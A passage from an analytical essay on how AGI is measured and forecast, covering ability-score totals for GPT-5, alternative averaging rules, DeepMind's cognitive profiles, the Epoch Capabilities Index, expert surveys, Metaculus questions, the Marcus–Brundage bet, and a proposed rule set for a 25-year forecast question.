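| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
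| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from earlier conversations | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way out of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Another version of the results gives GPT-5 a total of 58%.

Long-term memory storage is the only broad ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, but it also scored zero on many narrower ones, including avoiding made-up facts, visual reasoning, remembering sounds, and seven of the ten speed tests. It also got no credit for adaptation, which the researchers illustrate with a card-sorting test where the test-taker has to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

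The weights are a poor fit for GESDA's forecast. Adaptation is worth one point and common sense two, so a system with neither could score 97%. Some other points also relate to adaptability, including four for working out rules from examples and ten for storing new information. But a forecaster who cares mainly about adaptability and common sense would have to change the weights. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for common sense because the test covers only basic knowledge, such as what happens to the falling bottle.

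The top of the scale is also higher than the definition suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% describes someone who has mastered every area tested, not simply someone with a degree. Most well-educated adults would presumably score less, but without a human baseline nobody knows how much less. The tests are mostly descriptions of tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so graders can use the best material available at the time, but two graders could reach different totals.

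No 2026 model seems to have an official score. In August, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra would probably pass the card-sorting test, since it can work out the rules of whole games, but that would add only one point. Up to ten more points depend on whether saving notes in a file counts as long-term memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues would be reluctant to give those points. They call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness, such as rereading a huge conversation because it can't store anything permanently. They argue that rereading takes a lot of compute and fails when a task builds up weeks of material. That was a fair description of 2025 systems, but the argument is about performance, so a weeks-long memory test with ARC-style games could help settle it.

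### When an average hides a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the rule instead. He argues that abilities depend on each other, so a severe weakness in one limits what a system can do with the rest. One way to penalise weaknesses is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. For GPT-5's published profile, the two means are:

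Arithmetic: (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.57

Geometric: (0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

GPT-5 is either more than halfway to AGI or has made no progress towards it, depending on the rule used to combine the measurements. The table shows how much each rule's score changes when the profile changes.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest ability |
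|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage and retrieval merged | 61% | 54% | 20% |
| A system with 57% on every ability | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Fourati also considers the case in the second row, where a modest gain in memory adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and 54 to the geometric mean. A large jump is appropriate if memory limits everything else.

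The third row shows a more worrying problem with the geometric mean, which changes even though GPT-5 hasn't. The version of CHC theory with 16 broad abilities counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging them gives GPT-5 20% for long-term memory, which removes the zero. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on how the tester divides up the abilities, while the arithmetic mean barely changes.

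Splitting abilities has the opposite effect. When Fourati took the geometric mean of the skills within each ability, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, and its score for auditory processing fell from 60% to almost zero. He concludes that the published scores are inflated. But the drops come mostly from zeros on narrow skills, such as judging music, and a tone-deaf person can still follow a conversation.

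Fourati's final measure doesn't rely on a single mean. It uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Negative values of p give the weakest abilities even more influence. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. For the version of the results in which GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58%, this gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

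A score of zero would make M(p) zero whenever p is 0 or less, so the calculation replaces zeros with a floor of 0.000001, or one in a million. The choice of floor matters a great deal. For the 57% profile, the geometric mean is 15% with this floor, 31% with a floor of one in a thousand, and 8% with a floor of one in a billion. The final measure also changes, from about 23% with Fourati's floor to about 36% with a floor of 1%. Fourati suggests reading the floor as the lowest ability a test can detect, but no test with a few hundred questions could detect an ability of one in a million.

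He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 92.5% of those puzzles, but that doesn't show that its abilities were 92.5% balanced.

Fourati is right to object to averaging, but the 24% is no easier to interpret than the 57%. A stated minimum for each ability would address the same problem without a floor or an exponent, and readers could see which ability fell below its minimum.

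### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties but doesn't produce a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic faculties.

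Testers would first give a system many held-out tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tasks and results. They would then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. In the resulting profile, a system might outperform 95% of people in reasoning but only 20% in learning.

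This fixes the biggest flaw in the ten-ability AGI score, its lack of a human baseline. But the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and the researchers say that existing benchmarks aren't good enough to profile real ones. The worst gaps in the benchmarks are in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

The framework also treats memory differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. It measures what a system can do, regardless of how, and recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools. A system that reliably recalled last week's conversation from a file would therefore get credit for memory. The researchers acknowledge the risk that a system looking up historical facts online demonstrates search rather than memory. As a minimum safeguard, they recommend giving people the same tools.

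The framework has no overall pass mark, but the researchers say that a significant weakness in any faculty would probably leave a system unable to do some tasks that most people can do. They describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten. The share would be only 1 in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and 1 in 11 if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves. Requiring AI to reach the median on every faculty may be sensible, but most people would fail that standard, so "typical human" is the wrong name for it.

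Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, invited the public to design benchmarks to fill the gaps in testing. According to the announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the contest ran from 17 March to 16 April, offered $200,000 in prizes and covered five faculties: executive functions and the four with the worst gaps. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes how one entrant built an "Optimizer Benchmark" for the executive functions track. Entries like this can become part of a cognitive profile only once a representative sample of people has also taken them, which is a much larger job than writing them.

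### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a more statistical approach, combining scores from dozens of existing benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) without first deciding which abilities make up intelligence. The main difficulty is that different models are tested on different benchmarks. Developers stop running old benchmarks once every model does well on them, and early models would score almost zero on the newest ones.

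The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives a rating to benchmarks as well as models, much as chess sites rate puzzles as well as players. Ignoring lucky guesses and faulty questions, the basic formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

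A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose an easier benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a harder one has a difficulty of 180, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Expected score, easier benchmark | Expected score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 1% |
| 150 | 50% | 5% |
| 174 | 92% | 35% |

The easier benchmark separates the two weaker models well, while the harder one is better for comparing strong models. Models tested on both benchmarks link them, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

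Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record at the time. Its 24-point lead over GPT-5 is larger than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Small differences mean much less. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, scored 161.7, but each score had a margin of error of about three points either way. Even large differences depend on the statistical model behind the index. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

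A score of 174 is good evidence that Fable 5.2 does better than earlier models across a broad set of benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence of generality, because the index has no human pass mark and can't measure abilities that no benchmark tests. For example, lacking lasting memory doesn't lower a model's score if no benchmark requires it.

A single score also hides how unevenly a model performs across tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, but 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't prove that the model is worse at freelance work than its index value of 174 would predict. But someone who saw only that value wouldn't know that the model still fails at most of those projects. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity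 help show such differences. In its example, a model with a general ECI of 155 might have 160 in mathematics.

The set of benchmarks also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks would feed into the index. Adding benchmarks keeps the index useful as models improve, but Epoch AI refits everything together, so a model's value can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it. Anyone basing a forecast on the ECI would have to specify which edition counts.

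Adding people to the scale wouldn't be simple either. Ordinary adults can solve ARC's grid puzzles but would do little better than chance on doctoral-level science questions, while the leading models of 2025 were much better at the science. The index has to treat one kind of task as harder, so it would misrepresent either the people or the models.

### Is there one general factor in AI?

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's scores on mental tests and attributed it to a general factor, *g*. This factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

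AI systems show a similar pattern. Epoch AI ranked models on each of its benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for those of different types, so a model's results in mathematics are a fairly good guide to its results in coding.

Researchers measure the strength of a general factor by the share of all variation that a single weighted sum of the scores can account for. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the share is (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k. With four tests and a correlation of 0.9, it is about 92%. With four completely unrelated tests, it is still 25%. Shares from collections of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, and they vary a lot between studies:

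- David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66% for 591 language models on 12 tests.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half for a larger and more varied collection.

Much of this could reflect progress over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend from the scores, the share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain part of the general factor, but most of it remains.

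In Krakauer's paper, the general factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. Models may be specialising, but the second figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer says are too few to confirm this statistically.

The general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and they have different consequences for a forecast. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

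Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. A second, weaker pattern that Epoch AI found and named "Claudiness" is some evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic's Claude models of the time were unusually good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This matched Anthropic's priorities, which suggests that a developer's effort in one area didn't fully carry over to others. But the pattern was barely distinguishable from chance, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

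If the deep explanation is right, a forecaster can extend the trend of a single index and expect adaptability and common sense to rise with it. Under the contingent explanation, progress on each property depends on whether developers work on it, so each needs its own forecast. Separate forecasts are safer for now, because GPT-5.6 Sol nearly mastered the grid puzzles but didn't do similarly well on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

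Even a strong general factor wouldn't show that AI has general intelligence, because factor analysis describes how systems differ, not how capable they are. If every model in a study scored zero on long-term memory storage, there would be no differences on that test to analyse. The general factor could then account for nearly all the variation in the other scores even though every model lacked an ability that people have.

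### Human abilities as a map for machines

The ten-ability score and Google DeepMind's framework both take their categories from research on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists settled the structure of CHC theory long before anyone applied it to AI, so a company or critic can't redraw the categories to get a preferred verdict. But testers still have to adapt human tests to machines, choose the weights, decide what counts as memory and pick a rule for combining the results. GPT-5's scores of 57%, 24% and 0% show that these choices can matter more than the theory.

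The deeper problem is that short tests work in people because their abilities go together, which isn't always true of language models. Psychologists ask people to repeat a list of digits backwards because those who do well tend to be good at keeping track of other things too. A language model can reverse a list perfectly and still lose track of who is in the room in a film. GPT-5 had this kind of uneven profile, with full marks for working memory in text and none for sound.

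The categories used for human abilities might not fit AI. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and that AI may need a different set, just as children need different tests from adults. It also cites conflicting results for language models, with one study finding three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another finding only one.

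Krakauer's data allow a rough check of whether a theory based on people fits AI models. Two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, consist of mathematics problems and would both count as quantitative knowledge in such a theory. But after removing the general factor, Krakauer found that GSM8K grouped with a programming test and MATH with a test of doctoral-level science. The important division in these models may have been between routine procedures and difficult reasoning rather than between mathematics and other subjects.

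The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only 19 models. Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and sees this as a sign of specialised abilities underneath the general one. But removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally leaves remainders that nearly cancel out for each model, which by itself forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation. The two positive pairings are more interesting, though a larger study could easily overturn them.

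Factor analysis of machines has a sampling problem as well, because many AI models, unlike the people in a psychological study, are adapted copies of one another or learned from much the same text. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes the 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's study as only "nominally distinct". It also warns that a statistical association between scores does not identify the mechanism inside a model, and that comparing families of models requires separate evidence that the test items mean the same thing for each. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac thought their results were better described as "achievement" than intelligence, since they mostly reflected acquired knowledge and gave little sign of an ability to solve new problems.

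The human categories are still a reasonable checklist for a system that is supposed to match people, whether or not the abilities occur together in machines. A system that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real limitation. But testers can't assume that a system that succeeds at one task will succeed at similar ones, so each ability needs many varied tasks, including ones that would seem redundant for people.

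Researchers could test the assumption by giving many independently developed AI systems a full set of human tests and checking whether the same tests group together as in people. They would also need to check whether a system's score for an ability predicts how well it does on new tasks that supposedly require that ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that this second kind of evidence is still missing for its ten faculties. Until someone collects it, a high score for "learning" or "reasoning" describes performance on the tests under that heading, and forecasters should be careful about assuming more.

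## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

The *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone can score this prediction. Benaich scores his predictions each year, and when one has several conditions he judges it on all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to judge.

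A forecast question needs more than a definition, because small differences in wording can change experts' answers by decades. Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, provide the clearest evidence of this.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led four of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received replies from 2,778 people who had published the year before at six leading AI research venues.

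The team asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would use them, and both exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

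The table shows the year by which the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance, taken from the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart and in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible first or at the same time. Someone could cite the same survey to show that experts expected human-level AI in 24 years or in 93.

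Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last automated. Picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also have taken "automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced people, although the wording ruled this out.

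The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of it arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% date 34 years away. The team didn't know which form was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

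To pool the answers, the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement. Suppose three people put the chance by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2047, even though two of the three put the chance below 50%. Taking the middle answer would give 40% for 2047, and the forecast would reach 50% later.

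The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about 14 months apart. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The shift was probably a real change of opinion, because even the form of the question that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 survey. But an estimate that can change so quickly is much better evidence of what researchers thought in October 2023 than of when the technology will arrive.

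### Criticisms of the sample

Only 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened it, and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports concerns about the survey's focus on human extinction and its organisers' links to effective altruism, a movement that funds a lot of work on AI risk.

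Grace and colleagues replied that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. They described the subject only vaguely in the invitations and offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates. Grace answered the charge of bias by pointing to her detailed piece on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

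These replies make a large bias less likely but can't rule one out, because nobody knows what the other 85% think. If respondents put the chance by 2047 at 50% and everyone else would have said 30%, the average for the whole group would be 33%. Biased sampling is a poor explanation for the 69-year gap, though, because the team assigned the two questions at random within the same sample.

Grace and colleagues accept the more basic criticism. They warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and that large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of even the averaged answers. The next survey, from December 2024, supports the warning. Its median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), but AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes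 problem, in September 2026.

### One term with several meanings

In a survey in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used an easier definition of "high-level machine intelligence": a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The machine didn't have to be cheaper than a human. The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050.

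That range includes 2047, but the 2023 respondents expected a much more demanding achievement by about that date. Someone who put both surveys on one chart might miss this difference and conclude that experts' views had hardly changed in a decade. The samples also differed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the most cited AI researchers, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. People who attend such a conference are presumably more likely than most to think AGI is achievable.

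Other surveys define HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that defined it as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. Forecast dates for HLMI are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

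### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts, which anyone can submit. Its two best-known questions on AGI avoid the surveys' vagueness by each listing four tests, all of which one unified system must pass. The tests in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) are harder than those in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020).

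| Question | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test good enough for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Reportedly met; the contest no longer runs |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Met, and obsolete as a test of common sense |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score reached; the training condition is hard to check |
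| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | The main test outstanding |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Met, and too easy to separate leading models |
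| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers rarely report it |

The harder question's criteria come partly from a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. For the easier question, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single model. A newer model could probably match all three results, but its developer would struggle to show that the training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams, since models now learn from much of the public internet.

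The remaining test may also have become less informative. *Montezuma's Revenge* came out in 1984, and complete walkthroughs are easy to find online. A model that explored every room might be following one of them, which isn't possible in the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. The question could stay open because nobody has run an old test properly, even though AI systems have passed better tests of the same ability.

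In a copy of the site from the second half of 2026, Metaculus gave 3 September 2027 as the median date for the weakly general system, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed 15 April 2030 for the harder question in early December. That estimate has moved a lot:

| Date of the estimate | Median date for the general system |
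|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 |

After nearly two years of rapid progress, the forecast is back where it started. Some of the movement may reflect changing views about the robot or the Turing test, not about AI in general. Forecasters may also differ in how closely they read the criteria, so the site's median may mix predictions of when a robot will assemble the model Ferrari with predictions of when AGI, as each forecaster understands it, will arrive.

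Even careful readers of the criteria may doubt that meeting them amounts to AGI. None of the eight tests directly measures how well a system learns a job over months, and four separately trained skills in one package might be enough to meet the criteria. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the harder question is too weak at 76%. This is little more than the opinion of a few people, because the market is very small and its creator will decide the answer by personal judgement.

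### A bet with ten tasks

In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
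- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

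If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. On money alone, the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the odds are mainly a public statement of confidence.

The rules deal with several problems that the Metaculus questions leave open. Ten completely separate systems can't split the tasks between them, though some tailoring is allowed. Each task must take only modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A feasible task counts even if no one has bothered to attempt it. A panel that both men accept will decide, and it can consult anyone and take months.

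The bet is still open, with about 13 months to run. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but there were only 54 of them, and most of the relevant progress has come since. AI now looks strong on several of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar ARC games, though these are simpler than most commercial games. It also formalised a difficult proof, but the agreed test for proofs requires success on all 20 papers.

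Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two tasks. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, AI must succeed at everything else, including the Nobel-calibre discoveries. Hardly any person could do those three tasks, so Marcus could win the bet even if AI had reached an ordinary human level of general intelligence. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but a score of seven wouldn't strongly suggest that AI lacks it.

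Numerical conditions would need less judgement to settle than "Pulitzer-calibre". The conditions of another public bet, the subject of Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, include a score above 80% on competition-level APPS problems and a limit on major mistakes per 100,000 miles for Tesla's self-driving software. However, a system could meet such conditions without being general, and over 25 years named benchmarks would become obsolete, as most of Metaculus's have.

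### GESDA's sentence as a question

A 25-year question should therefore fix the kind of test in advance and leave the test items until later. The version below drops GESDA's condition that scaling must fail and counts the 25 years from December 2026.

Will a single AI system show adaptability, generalisation, common sense and causal reasoning at an ordinary adult level by 31 December 2051?

- Date: judges hold test rounds in 2031, 2036, 2041, 2046 and 2051. The answer is yes as soon as a system passes, and no if none has passed by the deadline.
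- System: each developer enters one working system per round and freezes it before the judges write the items. It may combine many models and learn during a test, but nobody may alter it, and the same version takes every test.
- Adaptability test: the system learns 30 unfamiliar computer environments. Five of them last four weeks, at an hour a day, and change partway through. The score depends on how much experience it needs to reach a set level.
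- Generalisation test: it solves problems in invented subjects from written instructions, without practice.
- Common-sense test: it chooses what to do next in everyday situations, which the judges sample at random from video recordings of homes and workplaces in several countries.
- Causal-reasoning test: it predicts the effects of interventions in unfamiliar physical and social situations.
- Secrecy and repetition: the judges publish the format and some examples now, but keep the real items secret. Nobody may add or remove an item because an AI system got it right or wrong. A system has to pass all four tests twice, with different items.
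- Human baseline: 1,000 randomly chosen adults from at least five countries take the same tests. The system must reach their 25th percentile on every test.
- Harness: the developer may use any memory and tools that it offers to all its customers, but nothing made for these tests. People get comparable tools. Neither people nor systems may get help from anyone else.
- Cost limit: running the system may cost at most 100 times what the human participants earn for the same tasks.
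- Judge: a panel of five, with no financial interest in any entrant. People who expect a yes choose two members, people who expect a no choose two, and those four choose a chair. A national standards institute, named now, fills vacancies by the same method.
- Fallback: if the 2051 round doesn't take place, the panel decides from public evidence whether any system would have passed. At least four members must agree, or the question is void and nobody's forecast counts.

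### What each rule prevents

The fixed date stops a forecaster from restarting the 25 years whenever someone repeats the forecast. Requiring a working system means that an argument that somebody could build one doesn't count. Requiring a single frozen version prevents a developer from entering a system specialised for games in one test and a system specialised for video in another, or from repairing the system after staff have seen the test items.

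Unpublished items reduce contamination and let the judges replace tests that have become too easy. However, sceptical judges could also make the tests harder as AI improves. The human baseline limits this risk, because a harder test lowers people's scores too. Judges also may not select items based on AI results, because they could otherwise search for oddities that people find easy and current models don't. For common sense, sampling everyday situations at random also helps prevent judges from choosing such oddities.

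Requiring two passes protects against luck. Suppose 20 developers enter each of the five rounds, and each system has a 1% chance of passing undeservedly. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If luck in one pass is independent of luck in the next, requiring two passes cuts this to about 1%. But an able system close to the pass mark may fail through bad luck in 2051 and have no later round to enter.

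The 25th percentile suits "ordinary adult level" because the system has to reach it on all four tests. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, about 48% of people would reach the 25th percentile on all four, while only 20% would be above the median on all four. The 25th percentile is therefore close to what a typical person could achieve. The judges can check the assumed correlations against each round's human data.

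The harness rule lets a system use its normal memory but excludes software in which a designer has already solved part of the test. The cost limit excludes systems that succeed only through enormous spending, but it is generous because the question is about what is possible rather than profitable. Astra's best run on the ARC games cost about 26 times as much per game as a human tester, which is within the limit. A lower limit would suit a forecast of effects on jobs, such as the five times human cost that Lee reports from a panel of forecasters.

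A balanced panel prevents either side from choosing the winner. The rules of Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the decision to agreement among "industry experts". One trader refused to bet on those terms, on the grounds that such experts are biased. A panel could still be wrong, but both sides would have accepted it before they knew the answer.

The fallback matters because organisations and contests often disappear. Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) concerned progress at a planned second contest, which never took place, so the question was resolved as "Ambiguous". A lack of money could easily stop the tests here, since paying 1,000 people $30 an hour for 150 hours each would cost $4.5 million per round in pay alone. Without a fallback, the question could then resolve as "no" for lack of funding, and forecasters would partly be predicting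 the judges' budget.

### A false pass and a false failure

A system could still pass without being generally intelligent. The judges publish the format in 2026, so developers would have 25 years to generate millions of similar environments, invented subjects and household scenes for training. The test items would be new but might differ from the practice material only in detail. A system trained this way could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a school kitchen or settle a dispute between neighbours. The judges could reduce this risk by putting a fifth of the items in unannounced formats, but that would make the question less predictable, and some forecasters would object that they hadn't agreed to those tests.

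The opposite mistake is to fail a system that is generally intelligent. A text-only system might learn new professions quickly and give excellent advice on everyday problems, yet fail the common-sense test because it can't watch the videos. A blind person would fail for the same reason, and blindness is no sign of a lack of general intelligence. The judges could offer written descriptions instead, but whoever wrote them would have to decide which details mattered, which is part of the common sense that the test is supposed to measure. GPT-6 Astra matched people on written questions and did far worse on pictures, so allowing descriptions could turn a system's failure into a pass. A forecaster has to decide in advance which of the two errors is more acceptable. The question above accepts the risk of failing a capable text-only system, because GESDA's sentence concerns systems that could cope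 with the world people live in, most of which has no written description.

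## Judging whether 25 years is plausible

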